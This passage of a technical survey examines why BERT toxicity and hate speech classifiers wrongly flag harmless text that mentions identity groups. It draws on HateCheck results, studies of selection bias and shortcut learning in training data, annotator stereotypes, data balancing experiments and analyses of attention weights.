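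Most HateCheck sentences come from templates filled with terms for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators from a trained team of ten checked each sentence. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, Röttger and colleagues dropped the sentence and all others from its template. Older template sets mainly compare identity terms with each other, but HateCheck also varies the context in a controlled way, so researchers can see which kinds of context a classifier handles badly.

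Balkır and colleagues trained the six BERT classifiers on three datasets, two of tweets (Founta and Davidson, named after their first authors) and one of Reddit posts (Vidgen). On each dataset, they trained one classifier to detect hate against identity groups and another to detect abuse of any kind. They then computed necessity and sufficiency on 120 openly hateful sentences, half about women and half about Muslims, leaving out those that a classifier had missed.

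They predicted that a classifier with high sufficiency for a term would flag neutral and positive sentences containing it. HateCheck has 45 such sentences for each group.

| Classifier | Sufficiency, women | Harmless mentions of women flagged | Sufficiency, Muslims | Harmless mentions of Muslims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
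| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

This prediction held with one exception. If we sort the twelve pairs of numbers by sufficiency, the error rate falls only once, between the two Vidgen classifiers' results for women. The hate classifier had a higher sufficiency than the abuse classifier but flagged three fewer of the 45 sentences.

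The match is partly expected because the two tests are similar. The method estimates sufficiency by putting "Muslims" into mostly harmless text and counting how often the classifier labels the result toxic. The harmless HateCheck sentences provide nearly the same test with text that people wrote. The agreement is a good sign that the estimates are sound, but it adds little independent evidence about why the errors occur.

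A classifier can use context for one group and largely ignore it for another. The Founta hate classifier's verdict on "These women disgust me so much" depended on the word "disgust", which had a necessity of 0.96. When "Muslims" replaced "women", the necessity of "disgust" fell to 0.20, and "Muslims" had a sufficiency of 1.

A single importance score can fail to show whether a classifier ignores the words around an identity term. SHAP, a widely used method that gives each word one such score, rated "Muslims" about equally important for the Founta and Davidson abuse classifiers (0.39 and 0.37). But the Founta classifier flagged 78% of the harmless sentences about Muslims, while the Davidson classifier flagged only 22%.

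The other prediction was that if an identity term is hardly necessary for a classifier to label a sentence toxic, the classifier should also flag hostile sentences that are not about a protected group. HateCheck has 192 of these, aimed at objects ("I really can't stand cauliflower"), individuals ("You make me sick") or unprotected groups such as artists.

| Classifier | Necessity, women | Necessity, Muslims | Abuse of objects flagged | Abuse of individuals flagged | Abuse of unprotected groups flagged |
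|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.82 | 0.89 | 5% | 15% | 19% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.54 | 0.65 | 37% | 72% | 45% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.58 | 0.91 | 2% | 18% | 37% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.82 | 0.83 | 14% | 28% | 26% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0% | 61% | 40% |

This prediction held only at the extremes. The Founta abuse classifier had the lowest necessity for both terms and flagged the most sentences of each of the three kinds, while the Vidgen hate classifier had the highest necessity and flagged almost none. For the classifiers in between, necessity had little relation to how many sentences they flagged. The Davidson and Vidgen abuse classifiers had nearly the same necessity scores, but one flagged 28% of the insults to individuals and the other 61%.

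Many of these flags are correct, because a classifier trained to find abuse of any kind should flag "I will hurt you". For the three abuse classifiers, then, only the sentences about objects are a clear test. The Vidgen hate classifier's near-perfect results may also be partly due to its training labels, which separate abuse of identity groups from abuse of individuals and of people with other affiliations.

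The sufficiency scores are also more robust than the necessity scores. When Balkır and colleagues filled the gaps with BERT's mask token instead of real words, sufficiency changed by at most 0.01, but every necessity score fell, one of them from 0.54 to 0.19. The broad trends stayed the same.

### Context ignored and context misread

A classifier ignores context if its prediction stays the same whatever words surround the identity term. It misreads context if those words change the prediction in the wrong direction, as when "deserves to die" raises the score and the "no" in front fails to lower it. Both faults produce false positives, so an error count alone cannot distinguish them. HateCheck can distinguish them because it includes neutral mentions of a group for comparison.

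Röttger and colleagues tested two BERT classifiers that detect hate, one trained on the Davidson tweets and the other on the Founta tweets. The table gives the share of sentences that each classifier flagged as hateful. Only the sentences in the top row are hateful.

| Kind of sentence | Example | Davidson | Founta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open hate | "I hate [group]" | 89% | 91% |
| Neutral mention | "I live with two [group]" | 79% | 41% |
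| Positive mention | "I love [group]" | 78% | 47% |
| Negated hate | "No [group] deserves to die" | 87% | 88% |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful" | 73% | 67% |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting" | 71% | 70% |
| Abuse of objects | "I really can't stand cauliflower" | 12% | 15% |
| Abuse of individuals | "You make me sick" | 72% | 45% |

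The Davidson classifier nearly ignores the context of identity terms. It flagged "I love" sentences nearly as often as "I hate" sentences, and it flagged counter-speech slightly less often than neutral mentions. Its flag rate stayed between 71% and 89% regardless of what else a sentence said about a group.

The Founta classifier responds to the words around an identity term but often fails to recognize when a sentence rejects hate. It flagged 41% of neutral mentions and 91% of open hate, so the hostile words made a large difference. But it also flagged 88% of negated hate and about 70% of counter-speech. Hiding the identity term from this classifier would not by itself teach it how "no" or "stop calling" changes the meaning of a sentence.

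The last two rows cover sentences without an identity term. The classifiers rarely labeled hostile sentences about cauliflower as hateful, so hostility alone was not enough. They often applied that label to hostile sentences about a person, although "You make me sick" names no group. Some false positives are therefore not caused by identity terms.

Röttger and colleagues also found that both classifiers passed at least 99% of harmless sentences with profanity. One caught 83% of the hateful sentences with profanity, and the other caught 73%. They conclude that the classifiers can distinguish between uses of the same swear word. They may be right, but their hateful sentences name a group and the harmless example they print does not, so a classifier that looked only for identity terms could also do well on this test.

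The percentages are averages over seven groups, and the Davidson classifier did much worse on one of them. It classified only 35% of the template sentences about women correctly, compared with 69% to 74% for each of the other groups. Results also seem to vary between training runs. Balkır and colleagues trained a classifier on the same Davidson tweets with the same main settings, but it flagged 18% of the insults to individuals instead of 72%.

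HateCheck sentences are artificial and average nine words, but people also write the kind of comment that these classifiers misread. In *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification*, Van Aken, Risch and colleagues (2018) examined 200 false positives on Wikipedia discussion pages and found that 17% quoted or referred to toxic language, such as "I deleted the Jews are dumb comment." Their system combined several classifiers older than BERT, but *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) reports that hate speech detectors still mistake counter-speech for hate, and that the error rate varies with the group under discussion. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) finds the same confusion in prompted language models.

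A classifier may do no better than chance at telling hateful sentences from sentences that reject hate. In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) tested three classifiers built on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Each classifier scored 140 HateCheck sentences of the type "[group] are disgusting" and 140 of the type "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting". The researchers then averaged each classifier's error rate over every threshold from 0 to 1. A classifier that gave both types the same scores would be wrong half the time at any threshold, for an average of 0.50. The three classifiers averaged 0.40, 0.41 and 0.50.

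Their explanation is that the classifiers had learned to treat a negative description of a group as sufficient for a toxic verdict. If so, the error comes from combining the identity term with "disgusting" while ignoring the rest of the sentence. Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024), in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, found a similar error in other detectors, which often classified harmless posts as hateful when the posts expressed negative emotions, such as sadness about hate speech.

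### Can friendly words cancel an identity term?

A classifier that has learned to treat friendly words as a sign of harmlessness may still fail to do so for some groups. Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Towards Procedural Fairness*, using a RoBERTa classifier already trained to reduce bias against identity groups. They added short sentences of the form "They are ___" to random tweets. The toxicity score rose by 0.22 on average with very negative adjectives and fell by 0.01 with very positive ones, so the classifier had learned to use sentiment.

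They then replaced the word "They" with each of the seven HateCheck groups and measured the effect inside the model. They averaged the CLS vectors of 50 sentences of one type, such as "Muslims are" followed by a very positive adjective, to get a direction in the space of CLS vectors. They then computed the share of 1,000 random tweets whose toxicity score would rise with a tiny step in that direction.

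For women, negative adjectives raised the score and positive ones did not, which is the correct behavior. For Muslims, Black people and gay people, the share stayed high from very negative to very positive adjectives. By this measure, adding "Black people are wonderful" to a conversation makes the classifier more likely to label it toxic. For disabled people, even very negative adjectives had no effect, which is the opposite error.

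Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that the identity terms outweigh the sentiment, but their measure counts only how often the score would rise, not by how much. "Muslims are terrible" may well raise it far more than "Muslims are wonderful", in which case the classifier would still be using the adjective. The result is good evidence that praise fails to cancel the effect of the identity term, but praise may still make a difference.

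### Facts and opinions

Tests on made-up sentences don't show what context classifiers miss in real comments. Zhao and colleagues examined one possible cue in their four datasets: whether a comment states facts or expresses an opinion. They used TextBlob, a program that works from a list of words, to score each comment's subjectivity from 0 (purely factual) to 1 (purely opinion), and compared the harmless comments that BERT flagged with the toxic ones.

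Among comments with one of the 25 identity terms, the false positives had a lower median subjectivity than the correctly flagged comments in all four datasets. For example, the false positive "Men and women are segregated in mosques" scored 0, while a correctly flagged comment that called women's tennis the most boring sport to watch scored 0.75. Zhao and colleagues found no consistent difference among comments without the terms.

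So BERT flagged both kinds of comment although subjectivity could have helped to tell them apart. Zhao and colleagues later gave BERT the subjectivity score as an extra input, in a model called SS-BERT. But the comparison doesn't establish that BERT ignored subjectivity altogether, because it leaves out the harmless comments that BERT didn't flag. If those were even more factual than the false positives, BERT was using subjectivity, but too little.

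The measurements are rough as well. Zhao and colleagues checked 80 comments on which TextBlob and a rival program disagreed strongly, and judged TextBlob more accurate on 77.5% of them. It still gave a score of 0.9 to a comment whose writer hoped that an attack would not cause hatred of Muslims. On the Stormfront test posts, BERT made only about 34 false positives per training run, with or without identity terms, so the comparison there probably rests on very few comments.

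### False positives that are really label errors

Zhao and colleagues print five false positives that contain identity terms, but some of these comments do not look harmless. One calls an attacker a "third world savage" and mocks the idea that Jews are to blame, and another complains that the media never mention "jewish supremacist ethnic cleansing" of whites. If the annotators mislabelled these comments, BERT was right to flag them, and the count of false positives is too high.

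Van Aken and colleagues judged 53% of 200 false positives from Wikipedia to be toxic under the dataset's own definition, but they questioned the labels of only 10% of 58 false positives from Twitter. The Wikipedia comments in Zhao and colleagues' study come from the same competition, and BERT made about 750 apparent false positives on them. If 53% of those were also toxic, BERT would have been right about roughly 400 of them. This is a guess, because the classifiers differ and the 53% depends on van Aken and colleagues' own judgment of the labels.

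Label errors can make up a large share of false positives even when they are rare in the data. If 100 of 10,000 comments labelled harmless (1%) are in fact toxic, a classifier that catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900 will produce 179 apparent false positives, 45% of which are label errors. This share grows as the classifier improves. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) reports doubtful labels in 41% of the errors sampled from HateXplain, but the task was to mark the toxic words in a post, and the errors included missed words.

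Mislabelled comments may also have exaggerated the subjectivity pattern. TextBlob gave both of the suspicious comments a score of 0, perhaps because neither contains many words from its list of opinion words. Annotators could mistake hateful comments that read like statements of fact for harmless ones, and TextBlob could score the same comments as factual. Such comments would lower the median for the false positives.

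HateCheck is nearly free of this problem. Röttger and colleagues kept only sentences whose labels at least four of five annotators agreed with, so when a classifier flags "I live with two Muslims", the classifier is wrong rather than the label.

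## Why does training teach a classifier to rely on identity words?

Identity words help a classifier predict the labels in its training data. In the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues used, "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. When they added 4,620 harmless texts containing identity words, the differences in false positive rates between these words shrank by 29%, so the training data are one cause of the false positives.

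### How data collection ties a group to hate

Abuse is rare on most websites. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that 0.1% to 3% of tweets are abusive, so a random sample of 10,000 might contain only 10. Kennedy and colleagues note that researchers therefore search for posts with certain keywords or collect posts from sites with a lot of hate speech, such as Gab and Stormfront.

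Keyword searches and random sampling can both tie a group's name to the toxic label. Keyword searches usually target topics on which people attack a group, so they miss the many harmless mentions of it elsewhere. On a site like Gab, even a random sample may have this problem, because many users mention the group only to attack it. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) calls the resulting link between certain words and high toxicity scores "lexical bias".

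Wiegand and colleagues compared two datasets of tweets, Founta and Waseem. The Founta dataset started as a random sample, to which more abusive tweets were added. The Waseem dataset came from searches for words that its creators expected to find near abuse. In the Founta tweets, the ten words most strongly associated with abuse were nearly all insults, slurs and swear words. In the Waseem tweets, the top ten included "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport", because many of the sexist tweets were about women as football commentators.

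A classifier trained on the Waseem tweets wrongly flagged many tweets that mentioned football or sport, much as other classifiers wrongly flag text that mentions Muslims. Wiegand and colleagues ran it on 500 new tweets that contained "football" or "sport", and it flagged 70% of them. When they read the tweets, they found that at most 5% were abusive. The classifier was FastText, a simple model without attention layers, so this kind of error can occur without attention heads and with words that don't refer to an identity.

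Identity terms can have equally strong links to abuse. In a smaller dataset from several websites, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts, although only 14% of all posts were abusive. In a collection of Facebook posts, even common Arabic names such as "Nahid" were strongly associated with abuse.

Testing a classifier on tweets from the same dataset as its training data hides the problem, because the misleading words improve its results there. When Wiegand and colleagues removed 25 topic words from the Waseem tweets, the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 80.5 to 74.7. With the words left in, a classifier trained on the Waseem tweets scored only 53 to 62 on five other datasets. The training tweets also came from very few people. One account, "Vile Islam", wrote 99% of the racist tweets, so a classifier could do well by learning that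 account's vocabulary.

Whether a search keyword becomes linked to abuse depends on how many of the collected posts containing it are toxic, since the search also returns harmless posts. Among the Waseem search words, "WomenAgainstFeminism" was associated with abusive tweets, while "gamergate" was associated with harmless ones.

Keyword searches also cannot be the whole explanation. Wiegand and colleagues count the Wikipedia comments and the Founta tweets among the datasets closest to a random sample. Yet "gay" was far more common in the toxic Wikipedia comments than in the others, and the BERT classifiers that Balkır and colleagues trained on the Founta tweets flagged 78% of harmless sentences about Muslims.

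### From word frequencies to a toxicity score

Dixon and colleagues published frequencies for 13 identity terms, seven of which are in the table below. About 9.6% of the comments were toxic, judging by the test set, which came from the same source. Multiplying a term's frequency in toxic comments by 9.6% and dividing by its overall frequency gives an estimate of the share of comments with that term that were toxic. The results are approximate because the published frequencies are rounded.

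| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Estimated share of comments with the term that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

Identity terms differ greatly in how well they predict whether a comment is labeled toxic. More than half of the comments with "gay" were toxic, but "black" and "atheist" had almost no predictive value.

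An example with invented numbers shows how such frequencies become a score. Suppose that 10% of 10,000 comments are toxic, and that a word occurs in 3% of the toxic comments and 0.5% of the harmless ones. The word then appears in 30 toxic and 45 harmless comments. The second row of the table shows the effect of counting each toxic comment nine times in training, which gives both classes equal weight. The link in the Wikipedia data was stronger than in this example, because the 0.5% for "gay" refers to all comments, not just the harmless ones.

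| Training | Toxic comments with the word | Harmless comments with the word | Chance of toxicity, given the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments as collected | 30 | 45 | 30 / 75 = 40% |
| Classes reweighted to be equal | 270 | 45 | 270 / 315 = 86% |

A classifier that used only this word would learn to give comments containing it a toxicity score of 0.40 in the first case and 0.86 in the second. With a threshold of 0.5, it would flag none of these comments in the first case and all of them in the second. Some studies, including the one by Kennedy and colleagues, reweight their data this way to offset the shortage of toxic examples.

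Other words in the comment can lower the score. The word in the example multiplies the odds of toxicity by 6, because it is six times as frequent in toxic comments. If "agree" is three times as frequent in harmless comments, it divides the odds by 3. If we treat the two words as independent, a comment with both would score 0.18 without reweighting and 0.67 with it. Because 0.67 is still above the threshold of 0.5, a harmless comment with both words would remain a false positive after reweighting.

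Reweighting multiplies the odds by 9 for every comment, with or without the word. In the ideal case, it therefore does not change the ranking of comments or the BPSN AUC, and a website could cancel its effect by raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. The word itself would still multiply the odds by 6.

### The selection-bias measure B2

Ousidhoum, Song and Yeung (2020), in *Comparative Evaluation of Label-Agnostic Selection Bias in Multilingual Hate Speech Datasets*, proposed a way to measure how far a dataset revolves around the keywords used to collect such data. They first run a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. They then compare each topic's words with the keywords, using word vectors in which words with similar meanings are close together. The measure, B2, takes the best match in each topic and averages over all topics T:

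B2 = (1/|T|) × the sum over all topics of the highest similarity between a topic word and a keyword

For example, suppose the keywords are "woman" and "migrant". If one topic contains "women", with a similarity of 0.8 to "woman", and another contains "migrant" itself, with a similarity of 1, B2 is 0.9.

Attanasio and colleagues treat B2 values above 0.7 as a sign of high selection bias. The three datasets on which they trained BERT all scored higher, with 0.858 for English tweets about misogyny, 0.852 for Italian ones, and 0.881 for the English part of MLMA, a collection of tweets about many kinds of hate.

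These values are weak evidence that the datasets link identity terms to hate. B2 doesn't use the labels, so a dataset in which half the mentions of women are harmless can score as high as one in which all are hateful. The share of hateful tweets was 45% in the English misogyny data and 88% in MLMA, but their B2 values were almost the same. Ousidhoum and colleagues also found that B2 tends to be high for any dataset, because a topic is likely to contain some keyword. And many of the keywords are slurs or insults, which a classifier should learn to recognise.

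The 88% is more worrying than the B2 value because only about 600 of the roughly 5,000 MLMA tweets in the training set were harmless, and all the harmless mentions of every group had to come from those 600.

### Why training can settle for a single word

A shortcut is a rule that predicts the training labels without capturing what the task is about, such as "a comment with 'gay' is toxic". Borkan and colleagues write that machine learning systems often learn the simplest associations that predict the labels.

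Fine-tuning changes a classifier's parameters in many small steps, each of which aims to reduce a measure of error called the loss. With the usual loss, each training comment pushes its own raw score s by this amount:

push on s = label − toxicity score

The label is 1 for toxic and 0 for harmless. At a score of 0.5, a toxic comment pushes s up by 0.5 and a harmless one pushes it down by the same amount. Each push changes all the parameters that contributed to the score, including those tied to the comment's words.

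In the reweighted illustration, all 30 toxic comments containing the word increase its effect at the start of training, and each counts nine times. A more precise rule, such as "the word together with an insult", is strengthened only by comments that contain that combination. If the insults vary, each combination may occur only once or twice. The single word therefore gains influence faster than the more precise rule.

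The pushes on the word cancel out once the average score reaches 0.86, because the toxic comments then push up by 270 × 0.14, or about 39, and the harmless ones push down by 45 × 0.86, also about 39. But each harmless comment still has a large error, so training keeps adjusting the classifier to use any feature that sets that comment apart from the toxic ones, such as "agree". With enough harmless comments that share such features, the classifier would learn to use the context.

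If nearly all of the few training comments containing an identity word are toxic, a classifier can treat the word itself as toxic and make almost no training errors. Dixon and colleagues argue that their own classifier could learn from context, but with too little data it had "no error signal" that required it to. "Queer" appeared in about 0.06% of their 127,820 training comments, or roughly 77, and only about 40 of those were harmless.

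BERT's reliance on identity words probably doesn't come from an inability to learn rules that combine words. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), a study of methods for explaining classifiers, describes shortcuts that depend on several tokens as trivial for a deep model to learn. One such shortcut would be treating "Muslim" plus "disgusting" as toxic, the error that Nejadgholi and colleagues suspected was behind the confusion over counter-speech.

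In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) provide the most direct evidence of shortcuts in toxicity data. They gave a language model 5,000 comments from the CivilComments dataset without their labels and asked it to propose surface patterns, each written as a test that a computer could run. A statistical filter kept ten patterns that were linked to a label. Six contained identity words, such as religious terms. The others included insults and frequent use of "you".

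To test whether BERT used these patterns, Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model edit each comment to remove the pattern, while a second model checked that the meaning stayed the same. Removing a pattern with identity words lowered the average probability BERT gave to "toxic" by 43 to 52 percentage points, and removing the insult pattern lowered it by 67 points.

These drops are upper limits. When a comment matched several patterns, the editing model removed them together, so an edit that took out "gay" may also have taken out "idiot". It is also hard to remove an insult without changing how toxic a comment is, so the 67-point drop is a poor measure of a shortcut. The edits to identity words are better evidence, but they can also change more than the identity word.

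When Ravuru and Srivastava ranked the individual words in these data by how strongly they were linked to the labels, the top ten were all insults. BERT relied on identity words even though these stronger clues were available. These measurements come from classifiers that had finished training, so they do not show whether single words gained influence first.

### Do annotators' stereotypes shape the labels?

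Identity words may also predict the labels because annotators judge comments about some groups differently. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2023) examined this in three studies covering untrained annotators, an existing dataset and the classifiers trained on it.

The first study recruited 1,228 American adults and kept the 857 who passed checks on their understanding of the task. The participants rated eight groups, including Muslims, women and liberals, for warmth and competence on a scale from 1 to 8. They then labelled 56 Gab posts that the original annotators had disagreed on, seven about each group. For each extra point of competence that participants gave a group, they labelled 3% more of the posts about it as hate speech, and their odds of disagreeing with other participants were about 25% lower. Warmth ratings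 made no significant difference.

People who thought a group was less competent labelled fewer posts about that group as hateful. A classifier trained on their labels would, if anything, flag fewer comments about the group, so this effect does not explain false positives on stigmatised groups.

The second study used the labels of the Gab Hate Corpus, which came from 18 trained annotators. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues measured stereotypes in language rather than asking the annotators about their views. They used word vectors trained on Wikipedia to measure how close each group's name was to lists of words for competence and warmth. Across the 5,535 posts that mentioned a group, names closer to the competence words had fewer hate labels, the reverse of the first study's result. The researchers suggest that trained annotators may be more alert to hate against groups with a low-competence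 stereotype, but also that Gab users may attack these groups more often. Either explanation fits the data, and the second requires no bias in the labels.

The third study trained each of three classifiers 100 times on a random 80% of the posts and counted errors on the rest. For BERT, a one-point rise in a group's competence score went with 20% fewer false positives, and a one-point rise in warmth with 8% fewer. The similarities for competence do not exceed 0.22, so a "point" must refer to a rescaled score. A one-point rise in competence also went with fewer false positives for RoBERTa (about 14%) and for a support vector machine (about 9%), which works from word counts and has no attention layers.

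BERT's false positive ratio varied widely between groups. It averaged 0.58 over all terms, but was 0.03 for "Buddhist" and 1.00 for several terms, including "bisexual". The exact values are hard to interpret because the stated formula divides the number of false positives by all posts with the term, while the text describes a ratio of 1.00 as BERT flagging every harmless post with the term. Some terms were also very rare. For example, "non-binary" appeared only 13 times in the test sets of all 100 runs combined.

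The link between stereotypes and errors may come from the content of the posts. If Gab users mostly attack groups stereotyped as less competent, a classifier will learn to associate those groups with hate even from perfect labels. The analysis of false positives accounted for how often each term appeared, but not for how often the posts containing it were hateful. The three studies are therefore good evidence that annotators' views affect their labels, but not that this effect causes the false positives.

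### What happens when harmless examples are added?

If the training data cause the problem, changing them should reduce it. Dixon and colleagues added harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training comments until comments with a given identity term were no more likely to be toxic than comments in the dataset as a whole. They did this separately for comments of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short and their classifier was sensitive to length. They labelled 1,000 of the passages by hand and found that 99.5% were harmless.

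The additions came to 4,620 passages, less than 4% of the original data. As a control, Dixon and colleagues trained another classifier with 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles. They trained each version ten times and tested it on template sentences.

| Measure | Original data | Random passages added | Passages with identity terms added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of differences in false positive rate between each term and the average | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
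| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

The control makes this experiment convincing. Adding harmless text alone did not reduce the differences, but adding the same amount of text with identity terms reduced them by 29%. The classifier's design stayed the same, and its performance on ordinary comments barely changed.

Most of the difference between terms remained. The published sums presumably cover all ten training runs, because the sum for one classifier cannot exceed 51 with 51 terms. If so, a term's false positive rate differed from the average by about 15 percentage points before the change and about 10 after it.

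One possible reason is that encyclopedia prose differs from online comments, so a classifier could learn that "gay" is harmless in encyclopedia prose and still treat it as toxic in a short comment. Balancing also removes only the overall link between a term and the label, so the term may still predict toxicity in combination with other words. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it used convolutional networks rather than BERT. BERT also has associations from its earlier training on general text, which training on new comments may not remove.

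Ravuru and Srivastava tried a related change with BERT, keeping its twelve layers fixed and retraining only the final linear layer on a balanced selection of comments. For each of nine patterns, the selection had equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, both among those with the pattern and among those without it. They measured accuracy separately for the toxic and the harmless comments about each of eight groups. The lowest of these 16 accuracies rose from 59% to 72%, while overall accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

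BERT's vectors must therefore already have contained information that the original final layer had not used well. But the lowest accuracy may have come from the classifier missing toxic comments, so the rise does not show that false positives became rarer.

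## Do the model's attention weights reveal this reliance?

Attention weights are a weak indicator of how much a BERT classifier relies on a word. Across five datasets of abusive comments, the average attention weight on a word correlated at only 0.06 to 0.17 with its importance to the score. In a different test on hate speech, attention weights did better than two common methods for explaining verdicts, but much worse than the best ones. These studies did not examine identity terms separately, so they offer little direct evidence that BERT puts too much attention weight on words like "Muslim".

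### Attention received and attention given

For each comment, an attention head produces a square table of weights, with one row and one column per token. The row for "muslim" contains the weights it gives to every token, including itself, when the head updates the vector for "muslim". The column for "muslim" contains the weights it receives. In the example below, the first row comes from the toy head described earlier, and the others are invented.

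| Token being updated | Weight on CLS | Weight on "muslim" | Weight on "agree" | Weight on SEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| muslim | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| agree | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| SEP | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Average received | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.38 |

Each row sums to 1, so the average weight a token gives is always 1 divided by the number of tokens, here 0.25. Only the spread of a row can vary, and entropy measures that spread. Columns have no fixed sum, so some tokens receive more weight than others.

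In this table, "muslim" receives an average weight of 0.35, but most of that comes from its attention to itself. CLS, whose final vector determines the classification, gives it only 0.20. In the last layer, only the CLS row can affect the score, because the standard classifier discards the other tokens' final vectors. In earlier layers, every row can affect the score, because the next layer uses all the updated vectors.

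"Over-attention" could refer to either measurement. If the attention weight from CLS to "muslim" is too high, the classification may depend too much on that word. If nearly all the attention weight from "muslim" goes to itself, its vector may contain too little information about the context. Either can happen without the other, so each needs its own evidence.

### Attention weights and importance in five datasets

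In *Does BERT Pay Attention to Cyberbullying?*, Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and colleagues (2021) trained BERT classifiers on tweets labelled for racism or sexism, insults from a Kaggle competition, and Wikipedia comments labelled for aggression or toxicity. The classifiers beat two older kinds of network on all five datasets, and the researchers wanted to know whether the attention weights explained why.

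They first examined how fine-tuning changes the weights. For the sexism data, they chose the five words that a simple word-counting model rated most typical of sexist tweets, and averaged the attention weights on these words over the twelve heads of each layer. In the last layers, the averages were much higher in the fine-tuned classifier than in the original BERT. The results were similar for words chosen by a measure of importance and for the other datasets.

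They don't state whether they averaged the attention weights a word receives or the weights it gives. They presumably averaged the weights received, since the average weight given depends only on the number of tokens, so fine-tuning cannot change it.

The increase looks like over-attention, but the experiment didn't measure whether attention to other words also increased. Many attention heads in the original BERT give most of their weight to special tokens. If fine-tuning moves some of that weight to ordinary words, a word like "today" may have gained as much weight as the words typical of sexist tweets.

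Elsafoury and colleagues next compared attention weights with each token's importance, which they measured using Integrated Gradients. This method starts from a baseline input that carries no information and changes it in small steps into the real comment. At each step it calculates the gradient, which is how fast the score rises as each token's vector moves towards its real value. A token's importance is its total contribution to the change in the score across all the steps.

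For example, suppose a classifier's raw score is s = m + 2md, where m stands for "Muslims" and d for "disgusting", and each runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). When both equal t, the score rises at a rate of 1 + 2t for m and 2t for d. These rates average 2 and 1 from t = 0 to t = 1, so "Muslims" gets an importance of 2 and "disgusting" an importance of 1, which add up to the full score of 3. The method splits the words' joint effect, the 2md term, equally between them.

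Elsafoury and colleagues applied the method to 1,000 random test comments from each dataset. For each token, they averaged the size of its importance over all its occurrences, ignoring whether it raised or lowered the score. They averaged each token's attention weights in the last four layers the same way, then calculated the correlation between the two averages.

| Dataset | Comments in the dataset | Distinct tokens compared | Correlation of attention with importance |
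|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, racism | 13,349 | 3,991 | 0.056 |
| Twitter, sexism | 14,742 | 3,878 | 0.108 |
| Wikipedia, aggression | 114,649 | 4,457 | 0.125 |
| Wikipedia, toxicity | 157,671 | 4,524 | 0.163 |
| Kaggle, insults | 7,425 | 4,452 | 0.171 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with variation in the other. For the highest correlation, 0.171, that share is only 3%. There is probably a link, because with about 4,000 tokens, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation above 0.03. Elsafoury and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the result when they describe it as no linear correlation, but the link is too weak to infer a word's importance from its attention weight.

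### What the averages can hide

A correlation between averages can be low even if attention weights match importance well within each comment. Suppose two comments each contain two words of interest:

| Word | Comment | Attention weight | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | short | 0.60 | 0.2 |
| pride | short | 0.40 | 0.1 |
| women | long | 0.06 | 0.9 |
| vote | long | 0.04 | 0.8 |

In both comments, the word with the larger attention weight is also the more important one, but across all four words the correlation between weight and importance is about −0.9. Weights are smaller in long comments because more tokens share the same total, so a word's average weight depends partly on the length of the comments it appears in.

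Many of the averages must also be unreliable. A tweet in these datasets has about 15 words, so 1,000 tweets contain roughly 15,000 words, or about four for each distinct token. Many tokens probably appeared only once, and the resulting random noise in the averages pulls a correlation towards zero.

The correlation also provides almost no information about identity terms. If 25 of 4,000 tokens are identity terms, they could receive far too much attention weight without noticeably changing the correlation. Elsafoury and colleagues also ignored the direction of each effect, so a word like "agree", which might lower the toxicity score, could be rated as important as a slur that raises it.

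They also averaged importance by part of speech. The highest averages were for auxiliaries (such as "is"), punctuation, determiners (such as "the"), prepositions and pronouns. They concluded that BERT relies on the typical syntax of each dataset rather than on the language of cyberbullying.

The result for parts of speech is weak evidence against heavy reliance on identity terms. It seems to contradict the SOC ranking by Kennedy and colleagues, in which slurs and words such as "jews" came near the top, but both results can be true. The average for nouns mixes "jews" with a huge number of neutral nouns, so a few very influential words would hardly raise it. Kennedy and colleagues instead ranked single words, and counted only effects that made a post look more hateful.

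### Insults, compliments and names of groups

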